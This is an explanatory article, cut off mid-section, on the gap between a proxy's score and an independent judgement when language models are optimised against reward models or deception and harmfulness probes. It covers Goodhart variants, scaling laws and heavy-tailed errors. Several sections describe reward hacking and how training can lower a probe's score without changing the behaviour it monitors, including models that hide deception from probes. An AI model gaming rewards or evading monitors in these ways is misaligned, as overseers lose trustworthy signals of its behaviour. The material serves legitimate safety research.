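# The gap between a probe's score and an independent judgement after a model is optimised against the probe

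## What is optimised, what is wanted, and the gap between them

A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept, such as dishonesty or harmfulness, in a language model's internal activations. Researchers first built probes to study and monitor models. Some now also train models on a probe's score, which moves them towards text, or internal states, that the probe rates as honest or harmless. The score is then a proxy for the behaviour the developer wants, and training can improve the score by more than it improves the behaviour. Finding out how much more requires a second measurement of the behaviour that is not used in training.

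The same problem appeared earlier with reward models. A reward model is a language model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and developers train chatbots to give answers that it predicts people will prefer.

### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model produces a long list of numbers for each token, called an activation. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) uses Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google DeepMind, whose activations contain 1,152 numbers in the smallest version tested and 5,376 in the largest. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. If honest and dishonest answers land in different parts of the space, a classifier can tell them apart without looking at the text.

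A linear probe does this with a flat boundary. Its score for an activation z is

score(z) = ⟨z, v⟩ + b

where v holds one weight for each number in z, the angle brackets mean "multiply pairwise and add up", and b shifts the threshold. Finding v and b takes labelled examples. Kumar put factual questions to the model under two kinds of system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation), one asking for honest answers and the other for deliberately false ones, and collected 1,000 responses of each kind. The activation at the last token of each response went into a logistic regression, a standard method that picks the weights so that the score predicts the label as a probability. Kumar fitted one such probe at every layer and reported the best layer, using examples that the fitting had not touched.

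Probes are usually graded by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. Kumar's best probes reached at least 0.998 at all four model sizes. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged. It therefore doesn't measure calibration, which is whether cases given a probability of 0.7 turn out positive about 70% of the time. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, checked both properties before they used probes to train a model not to make false claims.

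A simpler way to get a direction v is to take the mean activation of examples with the concept and subtract the mean activation of examples without it. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) explain that this difference of means follows how activations move when the concept changes, if other factors are controlled. A fitted probe may find a different direction because that direction separates the two classes more accurately. A probe can therefore detect a concept well but be a poor guide to how the model represents it.

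The probe's score is only a proxy for deception, even though its AUROC is almost perfect. In 29 to 41% of Kumar's "deceptive" examples, the model had not lied but had given the correct answer despite the instruction. The probe scored these just as confidently as the real lies, with an AUROC on the largest model of 0.998 for the true answers and 1.000 for the lies. It was therefore detecting something that came with the deceptive prompt, whether or not the model then lied. Kumar allows that this may be something like an intention to deceive, or merely a trace of which prompt the model received. On a different dataset, in which the model's stated answers contradicted its own estimated beliefs, the same probe's AUROC was 0.147. This is far below the 0.5 expected from guessing and means the probe mostly ranked the honest answers as more deceptive.

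### Optimising against a score

The mildest kind of optimisation is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Prasad and colleagues did this with up to 256 attempts at repairing a single false claim.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each answer's score serves as its reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard objective as the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. In preference training, a person, a reward model or a probe marks the better of two answers, and an algorithm such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the likelihood of the preferred answer relative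 to the other. A probe used this way affects training only through the labels it produces.

A loss on activations is more direct. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a positive probe score z marks a token as harmful or dishonest, and for a single probe the training loss contains the average over tokens of

max(0, 1 + z)

which is zero once a token scores −1 or lower. Training software computes how this quantity would respond to a small change in every weight of the model, and it does so by working backwards through the probe and into the activations.

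Fel and colleagues split the gradient of a probe penalty into two terms. The first changes which texts the model is likely to write, and the second changes the score of a fixed text by altering the activations the model forms while processing it. A "detached" score, which serves only as a reward number, contributes only the first term, while an "attached" score, which gradients pass through, contributes both. Training against an attached score can therefore improve the score without changing the output. Detaching the score does not fully prevent this, because activations still shift as the weights change, unless the probe runs on an unchanged copy of the starting model.

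Comparing runs also requires a measure of how far optimisation has pushed the model. The common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model π and the starting model π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of [log π(y) − log π₀(y)] over answers y that π writes

The KL divergence is the average, over answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. It is zero for two identical models. For best-of-n sampling, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, measured in nats. Four samples give about 0.64 nats, a thousand give 5.9 and sixty thousand give 10.0, so going from 5.9 to 10.0 nats takes sixty times as many samples.

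Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this measure and found a limit to it. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable effect. A model can drift in ways unrelated to the score, which adds KL without improving the score, and a small, well-aimed change can transform its behaviour while adding little KL. They conclude that KL is a good measure within one method but should not be used to compare methods. The direction in which KL is computed also matters. The KL term in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* averages over reference text instead of text from the trained model, and covers only benign conversations, so its values are not comparable with those of Gao and colleagues.

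### What makes a judgement independent

A judgement of the behaviour is independent if neither it nor anything fitted to it was used in training. In practice, the judgement comes from a group of people, a separate language model with a rubric, or a set of hidden tests.

Human judgement comes closest to measuring what we care about, but appearances sway it. Wang and colleagues mention that an authoritative tone and tidy formatting reliably win approval. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

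A language model with a rubric can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but it has blind spots that a probe or a trained model may share. Prasad and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to label the data their probes learned from, and later to measure the full system's 58% reduction in false claims. If Gemini tends to accept some type of false statement, the probe learns to accept it, training rewards it, and the final grading passes it, so no gap appears between the probe's score and the judge's. The researchers audited the labels by hand, which helps, but the judge is still only partly independent. The honesty experiment in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* kept the probes' training data and the final grading further apart. Its probes learned from a dataset of instructed lies, and DeepSeek v4 Flash graded the trained model on a different benchmark.

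Hidden tests, such as unit tests the model never sees, are hard to pass with output that is merely persuasive, but they check only part of what is wanted. Wang and colleagues point out that when a test used as a reward checks only the final answer, it passes a lucky guess as well as a sound derivation.

So every judge is also a proxy. If the judge is left out of training, training doesn't directly select for behaviour that it misjudges. This advantage shrinks as the judge's mistakes overlap more with the probe's.

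### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a pattern found in statistics is likely to break down when someone starts to use it "for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, argue that the law covers at least four mechanisms. The differences matter for probes because the mechanisms imply different things about the model's behaviour.

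Regressional Goodhart needs nothing more than noise. Let the proxy equal the goal plus a random error; then selecting for a high proxy value also selects for a favourable error. Suppose a developer draws 100 answers and keeps the one an honesty probe likes best. That answer is probably more honest than average, and it is probably also one that the probe overrates. If the goal X and the error Z are independent and normally distributed, Gao and colleagues show that the expected goal rises by a fixed share of the rise in the proxy:

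Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the error variance is one third of the goal's variance, three quarters of the apparent gain is real and one quarter is illusory. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is fairly benign, because under these assumptions the behaviour keeps improving whenever the proxy does. If the judged score falls while the proxy rises, there must be some other cause.

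Extremal Goodhart is one candidate. Optimisation moves the system outside the region where anyone has observed the link between proxy and goal, and there the link may weaken or reverse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolating and extrapolating, and adds that extremal failures are harder to foresee. Kumar's stress test indicates how this could affect a probe. When the largest model was asked to answer in eight unusual styles, including pirate talk and formal academic prose, the formerly near-perfect probe fell to chance on its activations. After Kumar refitted the probe with four of the styles included, it averaged 0.983 on the other four. Nobody was optimising against the probe in this test, but if training happened to move a model into a style absent from the probe's data, the developer would be relying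 on a score that no longer carried information.

In the causal variant, two quantities are correlated, but changing one doesn't change the other. If a teacher alters the marks on an exam, for example, the class average can rise without the students learning anything. A probe's score may likewise correlate with harmful behaviour without being part of what causes it, so training against the score may leave the behaviour unchanged. One result in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* seems to fit this pattern. When the probe stayed fixed during training, its score improved, but a separate grader found the answers about as harmful as before. Harmfulness did fall when the researchers kept updating the probes. The paper describes the failure as an instance of Goodhart's law without specifying a variant. The extremal variant could also explain it, because training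 may have moved the activations beyond the data the probe learned from. Manheim and Garrabrant expect the variants to occur together.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own. With a probe, that agent is a model that knows a deception probe is in use, has something to hide, and acts to keep its score low. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak for such strategies, and warned that the trends they measured might break down once models became capable of them. Fel and colleagues say "circumvention" where others say "obfuscation", because gradient descent only follows decreasing loss and has no intent. A misleadingly good score after ordinary training is therefore not by itself evidence that the model is scheming.

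El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, and that long tails favour the strong form. This suggests that rare, very large errors in a probe are more dangerous than frequent small ones. AUROC can miss this difference, because a few extreme scores among thousands barely change the ranking.

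### The gap, and a different kind of loss

Let P₀ and P₁ be the average proxy score before and after optimisation, and J₀ and J₁ the average independent judgement of the same two models. With higher values meaning better behaviour and both quantities on one scale,

gap = (P₁ − P₀) − (J₁ − J₀)

In a hypothetical example, an honesty probe calibrated to estimate the percentage of honest answers gives a model a score of 60 before training and 90 after. Human judges put the two at 58 and 70. The proxy improved by 30 points and the judged behaviour by 12, so the gap is 18. The probe's score was already two points too high before training, and subtracting the improvements removes that error because training did not cause it. A gap of zero can mean that the behaviour improved as much as the probe's score did, or that neither changed, so both improvements should be reported with the gap. The gap is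 negative when the judged improvement is larger than the improvement in the probe's score.

The single-scale condition is hard to meet because the raw score of a probe or a reward model comes in arbitrary units. Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model so that the starting model averaged zero, and recalibrated the proxies. The difference between their proxy and reference scores is therefore a gap as the formula defines it, and they interpret it as the shortfall between predicted and actual reward. Wang and colleagues define a "proxy gap" for each output as the true objective minus the proxy reward, which reverses the sign. Nobody observes the true objective, so a measurable version has to use a judge's score instead.

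Training can also damage the probe as a detector. On the trained model, it may no longer rank dishonest answers above honest ones, which lowers its AUROC. This is a separate problem, and either can occur without the other. Fel and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task properly. They found that passing gradients through the probe's score substantially degraded the original probe, even in runs where training had suppressed the hacking. A newly fitted linear probe could detect the concept again.

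In the reverse case, a gap opens even though the probe detects dishonesty as well as before. Best-of-n does not change the model's weights, so the probe works equally well across the model's ordinary answers, but the selected answers are worse than their scores imply. Training could also lower every answer's dishonesty score by the same amount without changing the model's behaviour. The AUROC would stay the same, and the gap would account for all of the apparent improvement.

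Prasad and colleagues' reward probes seem to have kept working after the model was trained. They chose successful repairs about equally often whether they ran on the trained model's activations or the starting model's. This is good evidence that the probes still ranked repairs properly, but weaker evidence about the gap, because Gemini was used both to train the probes and to decide which repairs had succeeded.

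## 2020 to 2022: the first curves of proxy reward against gold reward

Researchers first measured this kind of gap with reward models, some years before anyone used probes in training. The earliest curve comes from a text summarisation project in which people judged the summaries. A later project used a second reward model as the judge instead of people, and collected enough data to fit formulas to the curves.

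### Learning a reward from comparisons

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models at OpenAI to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. They paid labellers to read a post with two summaries and pick the better one, and gathered 64,832 such comparisons. Their reward model began as a language model that could already summarise. They added a final layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for a post x and a summary y, and trained the model to minimise the average of

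−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where y₁ is the summary the labeller chose, y₂ is the other one, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) converts any number into a probability. The loss is small when the chosen summary scores well above the rejected one. The difference between two scores is therefore a prediction in log-odds. A summary that scores 1 point higher than another should win about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 2 points higher should win about 88%. Only differences matter, so the zero point is arbitrary, and the researchers placed it at the average score of the summaries that people had written.

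Stiennon and colleagues then used the reward model's score as the reward in reinforcement learning, with the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm, and subtracted the usual KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. They say the penalty encourages the model to keep exploring instead of settling on one kind of output, and keeps its summaries close to those the reward model learned from.

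With a moderate penalty, the method worked well. Labellers preferred the summaries of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights), to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43%.

### Human preference under stronger optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise against a reward model by training a series of models against an earlier version of it, with KL penalties of different strengths. Labellers compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, the labellers' preference fell below the reward model's prediction, and eventually the two became anti-correlated. Because the reward model's score is in log-odds, it converts into a predicted win rate that can be plotted on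 the same axis as the labellers' votes. The experiment therefore met the single-scale condition for measuring a gap.

The most heavily optimised model had moved 250 nats from its starting point, compared with 18 and 14 nats for the project's two final models. Its summaries still gave the rough gist of each post, but they were long, misspelt and formulaic, and many ended with the same plea for help. These faults were obvious, but Stiennon and colleagues expected the mistakes of more capable systems to be subtler. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) puts the usual turning point in settings such as summarisation at around 10 nats of reinforcement learning, though the figure depends on the reward model and the training method.

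The project also tested ROUGE, an older formula that scores a summary by its word overlap with a reference summary. When the researchers used best-of-n to select for ROUGE, human preference peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than when they selected for a reward model. ROUGE rankings matched labellers' preferences on about 57% of pairs of summaries from a model trained by imitation, but on only about 50%, which is chance level, of pairs from models trained on human feedback.

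The larger reward model's agreement with labellers also dropped, from 70% to 62%. But on the same two kinds of pairs, the labellers' agreement with one another fell from 71% to 60% (with a standard error of 6 points on the 60%). Much of the reward model's decline may therefore reflect harder comparisons, since two summaries from a well-trained model are often about equally good. A fall in a proxy's agreement with people is hard to interpret unless researchers also measure how often people agree with each other.

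One of the reward model's errors was a bias towards longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the new version higher only about two thirds of the time, whereas other people preferred it about three quarters of the time. The trained models wrote longer summaries, and labellers seem to have rewarded this too. Controlling for length reduced the preference for the models' summaries by about 5 percentage points.

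### A gold model in place of people

The 2020 curve followed one reward model through a few levels of optimisation. Fitting a formula takes many curves, and with human judges every point on them costs money. Estimating a win rate near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 comparisons, and neighbouring points on a curve may differ by little more than a percentage point.

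Gao and colleagues avoided the cost by using a reward model's score as the true reward. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which had trained language models to follow instructions. A policy (the language model being optimised) wrote two answers to the same prompt, the gold model scored both, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They produced 100,000 comparisons this way and set aside 10% for testing.

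The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000. They dropped two smaller models whose accuracy was close to chance. The training labels recorded only which answer in each pair had won, as human labels would have. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments and 6 billion in one comparison. The researchers optimised it against a proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

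A statistical shortcut made the best-of-n curves cheaper. OpenAI explains that one batch of N answers can serve for every n up to N. Rank the answers by proxy score from worst to best. The answer at rank k wins in a random group of n if the other n − 1 members all come from the k − 1 answers below it, which has probability

C(k − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four answers and n = 2, the probabilities from worst to best are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives the expected gold score of best-of-2, with no need to draw fresh pairs.

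Gao and colleagues show answers to one prompt, a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. They used a proxy with 12 million parameters to select the highest-scoring of n answers. With n = 10, the selected answer was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it was an answer about a tornado, and the proxy score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. The gold score recovered at larger n. Scores on single prompts are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

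### The two fitted laws

The formulas use the square root of the KL divergence,

d = √KL(π ‖ π₀)

because KL behaves like a squared distance. For best-of-n, the gold reward follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where log is the natural logarithm. The starting model has a gold reward of zero by convention, so R is the improvement. In the best-of-n law, α is the initial rate of improvement per unit of d, and β sets how quickly overoptimisation wears the improvement away. Each method has its own α and β, which also depend on the proxy.

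Gao and colleagues found these forms by trying candidates rather than deriving them from a theory, so predictions beyond the fitted data matter more than how well the forms fit it. They settled on the best-of-n law when they had results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the law held. The evidence for the reinforcement-learning law is weaker. They fitted it to the low-KL part of existing curves and checked that it extended to the rest, but they had chosen the form after seeing all the curves. It also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to the starting model. A variant with log(1 + d) avoids this problem but extrapolated substantially worse.

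Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n,

R′(d) = α − 2βd = 0, so d* = α/(2β) and R(d*) = α²/(4β)

(One figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the position of the peak.) The improvement is back to zero at d = α/β, twice the distance of the peak. For reinforcement learning,

R′(d) = α − β log d − β = 0, so d* = e^(α/β − 1) and R(d*) = βd*

and the improvement returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Relative to its peak, the reinforcement-learning curve therefore declines more slowly.

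### A worked curve

Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. These numbers are invented. Suppose also that the proxy score keeps rising as αd, at the rate at which the gold reward first rose. The gap is then

αd − d(α − βd) = βd² = β × KL

| d | KL | n (approx.) | proxy gain | gold gain | gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
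| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The gold gain peaks at d = 2, where the developer picks the best of about 150 answers. The gap there is 1, as large as the gain. Under the same assumption, the gap equals the gain at the peak for any α and β, so half of the proxy's improvement at that point is illusory. A gap can open long before optimisation starts to lower the gold reward, and a developer who stopped at the first sign of one would give up most of the available improvement.

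The rows for d = 1 and d = 3 have the same gold gain, so a judge who saw only the final answers would rate the two policies equally. But the gap between proxy and gold is nine times as large at d = 3. Someone who knows both scores can tell that more optimisation would help the first policy and hurt the second. At d = 4 the proxy gain is largest, but the policy is no better than it was at the start.

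A real proxy's score follows αd only approximately. Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores rose roughly linearly with d but curved enough that a linear fit predicted them badly, and they did not find a satisfactory formula. The proxy's slope can also differ from α. If the slope is a, the gap becomes (a − α)d + βd², and Gao and colleagues attribute the first term to noise in the proxy.

For reinforcement learning, suppose α = 1 and β = 0.5, which are also invented values. The gain peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72, or 7.4 nats, and falls back to zero at 55 nats. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak out to 20 nats and raises it to 1.79. The position of the peak depends exponentially on 1/β, so a modest error in estimating β produces a large error in the predicted stopping point.

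### What changed the curves

With the policy and the amount of data fixed, a larger proxy reward model helped by lowering β, which fell smoothly and roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed, so β alone described the effect of proxy size. These trends let Gao and colleagues predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size.

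More comparisons also helped, though the trends in α and β were less tidy. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size stayed close to chance, and larger proxies did not need many fewer comparisons to rise above it. Repeating the same comparisons helped less than adding new ones. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on this task. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686 and four passes reduced it to 0.684, whereas one pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. The researchers warn that the threshold may be specific to their set-up, since it contradicted other results inside OpenAI.

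They also asked whether two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, even if they differed in size and training data. They found weak evidence for this. If it held generally, a developer could estimate a proxy's robustness before optimising against it.

Policy size had a surprisingly small effect on over-optimisation, given that a more capable policy might be expected to exploit a proxy's errors sooner. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost identical. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that comparing only two sizes could hide a trend.

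The KL penalty was less useful than its role in the 2020 project suggests. It kept the policy from moving as far, which can prevent overoptimisation as stopping training early does. At any given KL, however, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy score than runs without one but the same gold score. The penalty therefore widened the gap, and the researchers left it out of their other experiments. They had some evidence that this result was particularly sensitive to training settings, so it is a weak basis for advice about penalties in general.

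Best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two scores but reached a higher gold peak. Stiennon and colleagues had seen something similar with human judges, who found summaries from best-of-n and PPO about equally good at equal average reward, although PPO had moved further from the starting model. The proxy score is thus a better basis than KL for comparing different methods.

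Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and refit the reward model. Gao and colleagues worked out what their law implies for this, without running the experiment. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, and suppose that α and β stay the same and that distances add up. Each stage contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

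R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Refitting therefore adds βd log k to the gold reward. On these assumptions, the peak moves k times further out and becomes k times higher. The gain can't keep growing with k, because the law fails for very short stages. Its direction agrees with the later finding in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* that updated probes did better than a fixed one.

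### Limits of the 2022 results

These findings come from small models and one collection of prompts, mostly with default training settings. Gao and colleagues saw visually similar curves in WebGPT, a question-answering project, but called for tests elsewhere. Later tests in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning law also fits direct preference training. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed a different law after experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters.

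A deeper limit is that the gold model only stands in for human judgement. It always ranks the same two answers the same way, whereas the labellers in the 2020 project agreed with one another on only 72% of their training comparisons. It also makes mistakes. In the riddle example, it gave 0.55 to the answer that won with n = 30,000, which was about a pothole, and 0.48 to "A sponge". The experiments compare the proxy only with the gold model, so they don't measure how far the gold model departs from what people want.

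The gold model's errors may also resemble the proxy's, which would hide part of the gap, as Gemini's double role could in the work of Prasad and colleagues. The two reward models share an architecture, and the proxy learned from the gold model's choices. In the version published in 2023, Gao and colleagues therefore say their method gives only a lower bound on overoptimisation, and they expect the underestimate to grow as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. Their largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model, so larger proxies may look better partly because they share more of the gold model's mistakes.

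## 2023 to 2026: why reward-model gaps arise and how they have been reported since

Gao and colleagues described the gap with formulas they found by trial, which did not explain why it arises. Later work has offered several explanations. Random error in the proxy is enough to open a gap, but the gold score falls only if there is something more, such as rare and very large errors, or errors that favour bad answers.

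### A gap from noise alone

The simplest explanation of the gap is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. If the proxy is the target X plus an independent error Z, and X and Z are both normally distributed, the target rises on average by Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) times the proxy's gain.

If the target has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, their variances are 1 and 0.25, so the target accounts for 1/1.25, or 0.8, of the proxy's variance. If a developer selects answers that score 2 points above average on the proxy, the target rises by 1.6 on average and the gap is 0.4. Keeping the best of about 17 answers raises the proxy score by about this much. The gap would appear even if the model did not exploit the proxy and had never been trained on the score.

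*Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because a developer who knows how noisy the proxy is can correct for it with Bayes' rule. In the example, that developer would multiply every proxy gain by 0.8, and the gap would vanish. But the same answer would still score highest, so the correction would improve the forecast without changing the behaviour. A noiseless proxy would have picked better answers, with a target gain of about 1.8 instead of 1.6 from the same 17 attempts.

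Independent normal noise never makes the target fall, so it can't explain the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues saw.

### Rare, very large errors

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also modelled the measure as the target plus an error, but gave the error a power-law distribution, in which extreme values are far more common than in a normal one. If the error's tail is thicker than the target's, the measure and the target are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring cases. Selecting for even higher scores within that group then lowers the target.

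Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a KL penalty protects against such errors. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

e^(tx) × Pr(value > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

Power laws are heavy-tailed and normal distributions are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence as small as one likes. To construct it, they take all the answers that score above a threshold t and raise their combined probability to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average score, and for large t the KL cost is roughly

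(c/t) × log[(c/t) / Pr(score > t)]

With a heavy tail, the KL divergence from the starting model needed to raise the average score by a fixed amount goes to zero as the score threshold t increases. Suppose the starting model exceeds a score of t with probability 1/t³. At t = 100, one answer in a million exceeds the threshold. Raising that share to one in 20 adds about 7.5 to the average score and requires a KL divergence of 0.5 nats. At t = 10,000, a share of one in 2,000 adds the same 7.5 but requires only 0.01 nats. If the scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, moving 5% of answers above 100 would require about 250 nats.

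If the target is light-tailed, a small KL divergence allows only a small change in its average. The policy just described therefore has a very high proxy score but is no better than the starting model, so the gap equals the proxy's entire improvement. Selecting answers whose proxy score exceeds a threshold can fail in the same way. When the proxy score is the sum of the target and a heavy-tailed error, an extreme score usually comes from an extreme error rather than from moderately high values of both. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the target's, the average target among the selected answers falls back to its starting value as the threshold rises. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the target, and the target has no upper limit, that average keeps growing.

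These theorems show that bad policies exist, but they don't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty is more likely to let both the score and the KL divergence grow, which may still improve the target. They worry more about a fixed cap on KL. A policy at the cap can raise its score by making rare exploits more extreme, but to stay within the cap it must also exploit less often or give worse ordinary answers. Once the score is very high, they argue, giving worse ordinary answers lowers the score less than exploiting less often.

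A bounded score rules out this failure, and the probe loss max(0, 1 + z) is suitably bounded because it cannot fall below zero. But bounding a score can cause other errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent with heavy-tailed real profits, which would learn to ignore huge gains and losses if its reward were clipped.

To test whether real reward models' scores have heavy tails, the researchers used two open models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts from a chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would diverge from the starting model by more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.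 The search covered only a tiny part of the space of sequences, so the results are evidence against heavy tails in ordinary use but don't rule them out.

### Errors that favour bad answers

If a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the target should not fall under optimisation, yet Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on quality, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

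They give an example in which quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers, but for answers with quality between −1 and 1 it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has a light tail. Even so, nearly all of the very highest scores belong to middling answers with a lucky error. As the selection threshold rises, average quality settles at a finite value instead of growing. (The paper gives this value as 0, but selection favours the upper end of the middling range, so it should be 1.)

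Wang and colleagues suggest how errors could come to depend on quality in language models. A reward model compresses many considerations into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may get the same score. Training then pushes the model towards whichever is easier to produce. If the fabricated argument is easier, the proxy's errors are largest where quality is lowest, and the multiplier of 0.8 from the noise example would be far too high. A developer can't detect this by measuring the proxy's noise on ordinary answers, and would need to judge the answers that optimisation selected.

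### When a proxy stops helping in reinforcement learning

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) gave a geometric explanation that involves no random error. They studied small artificial environments in which an agent moves between a limited number of states. A policy corresponds to a list of how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Its expected reward is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that action in that state. The achievable lists form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function corresponds to a direction of movement through it.

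An optimiser starting inside the solid moves in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true reward rises too. When the optimiser reaches a face, it slides along it in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest. If this new direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true reward starts to fall. The optimiser turns again at each new face, where the same thing can happen.

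Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the true reward falls when a proxy is optimised, using grid worlds, tree-shaped environments and random environments with up to 512 states. For each true reward, they made ten proxies by blending it in different proportions with a second, randomly drawn reward. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. This percentage depends on the mix of environments and can't be applied to language models. It also excludes any experiments in which the proxy improved more than the true reward but the true reward didn't fall.

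The geometry leads to a rule for when to stop. Let φ be the angle between the optimiser's current movement and the proxy's direction, and suppose that the true reward's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. In the worst case, the movement is φ + θ away from the true reward's direction. It is sure to help only if φ + θ is below 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ > sin θ. The proxy's gain per unit of distance is L cos φ, where L is the proxy's maximum rate of gain, so training should stop once

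proxy gain per unit of distance < L sin θ

If θ is 30 degrees, this happens when the proxy is improving at less than half its maximum rate.

The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. By design, it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ could fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. It also needs a reliable value for θ, because the protection may fail entirely if the true angle is larger. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with expensive evaluations such as expert judgement, so the rule still needs an independent judge.

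### Ensembles of reward models

A more practical idea is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a version of Gao and colleagues' experiment built from open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold score. Because human labellers often disagree, the researchers also ran a version with 25% of the training labels flipped.

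Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. Coste and colleagues combined the five scores by taking the mean, by taking the lowest score, or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

mean − λ × variance

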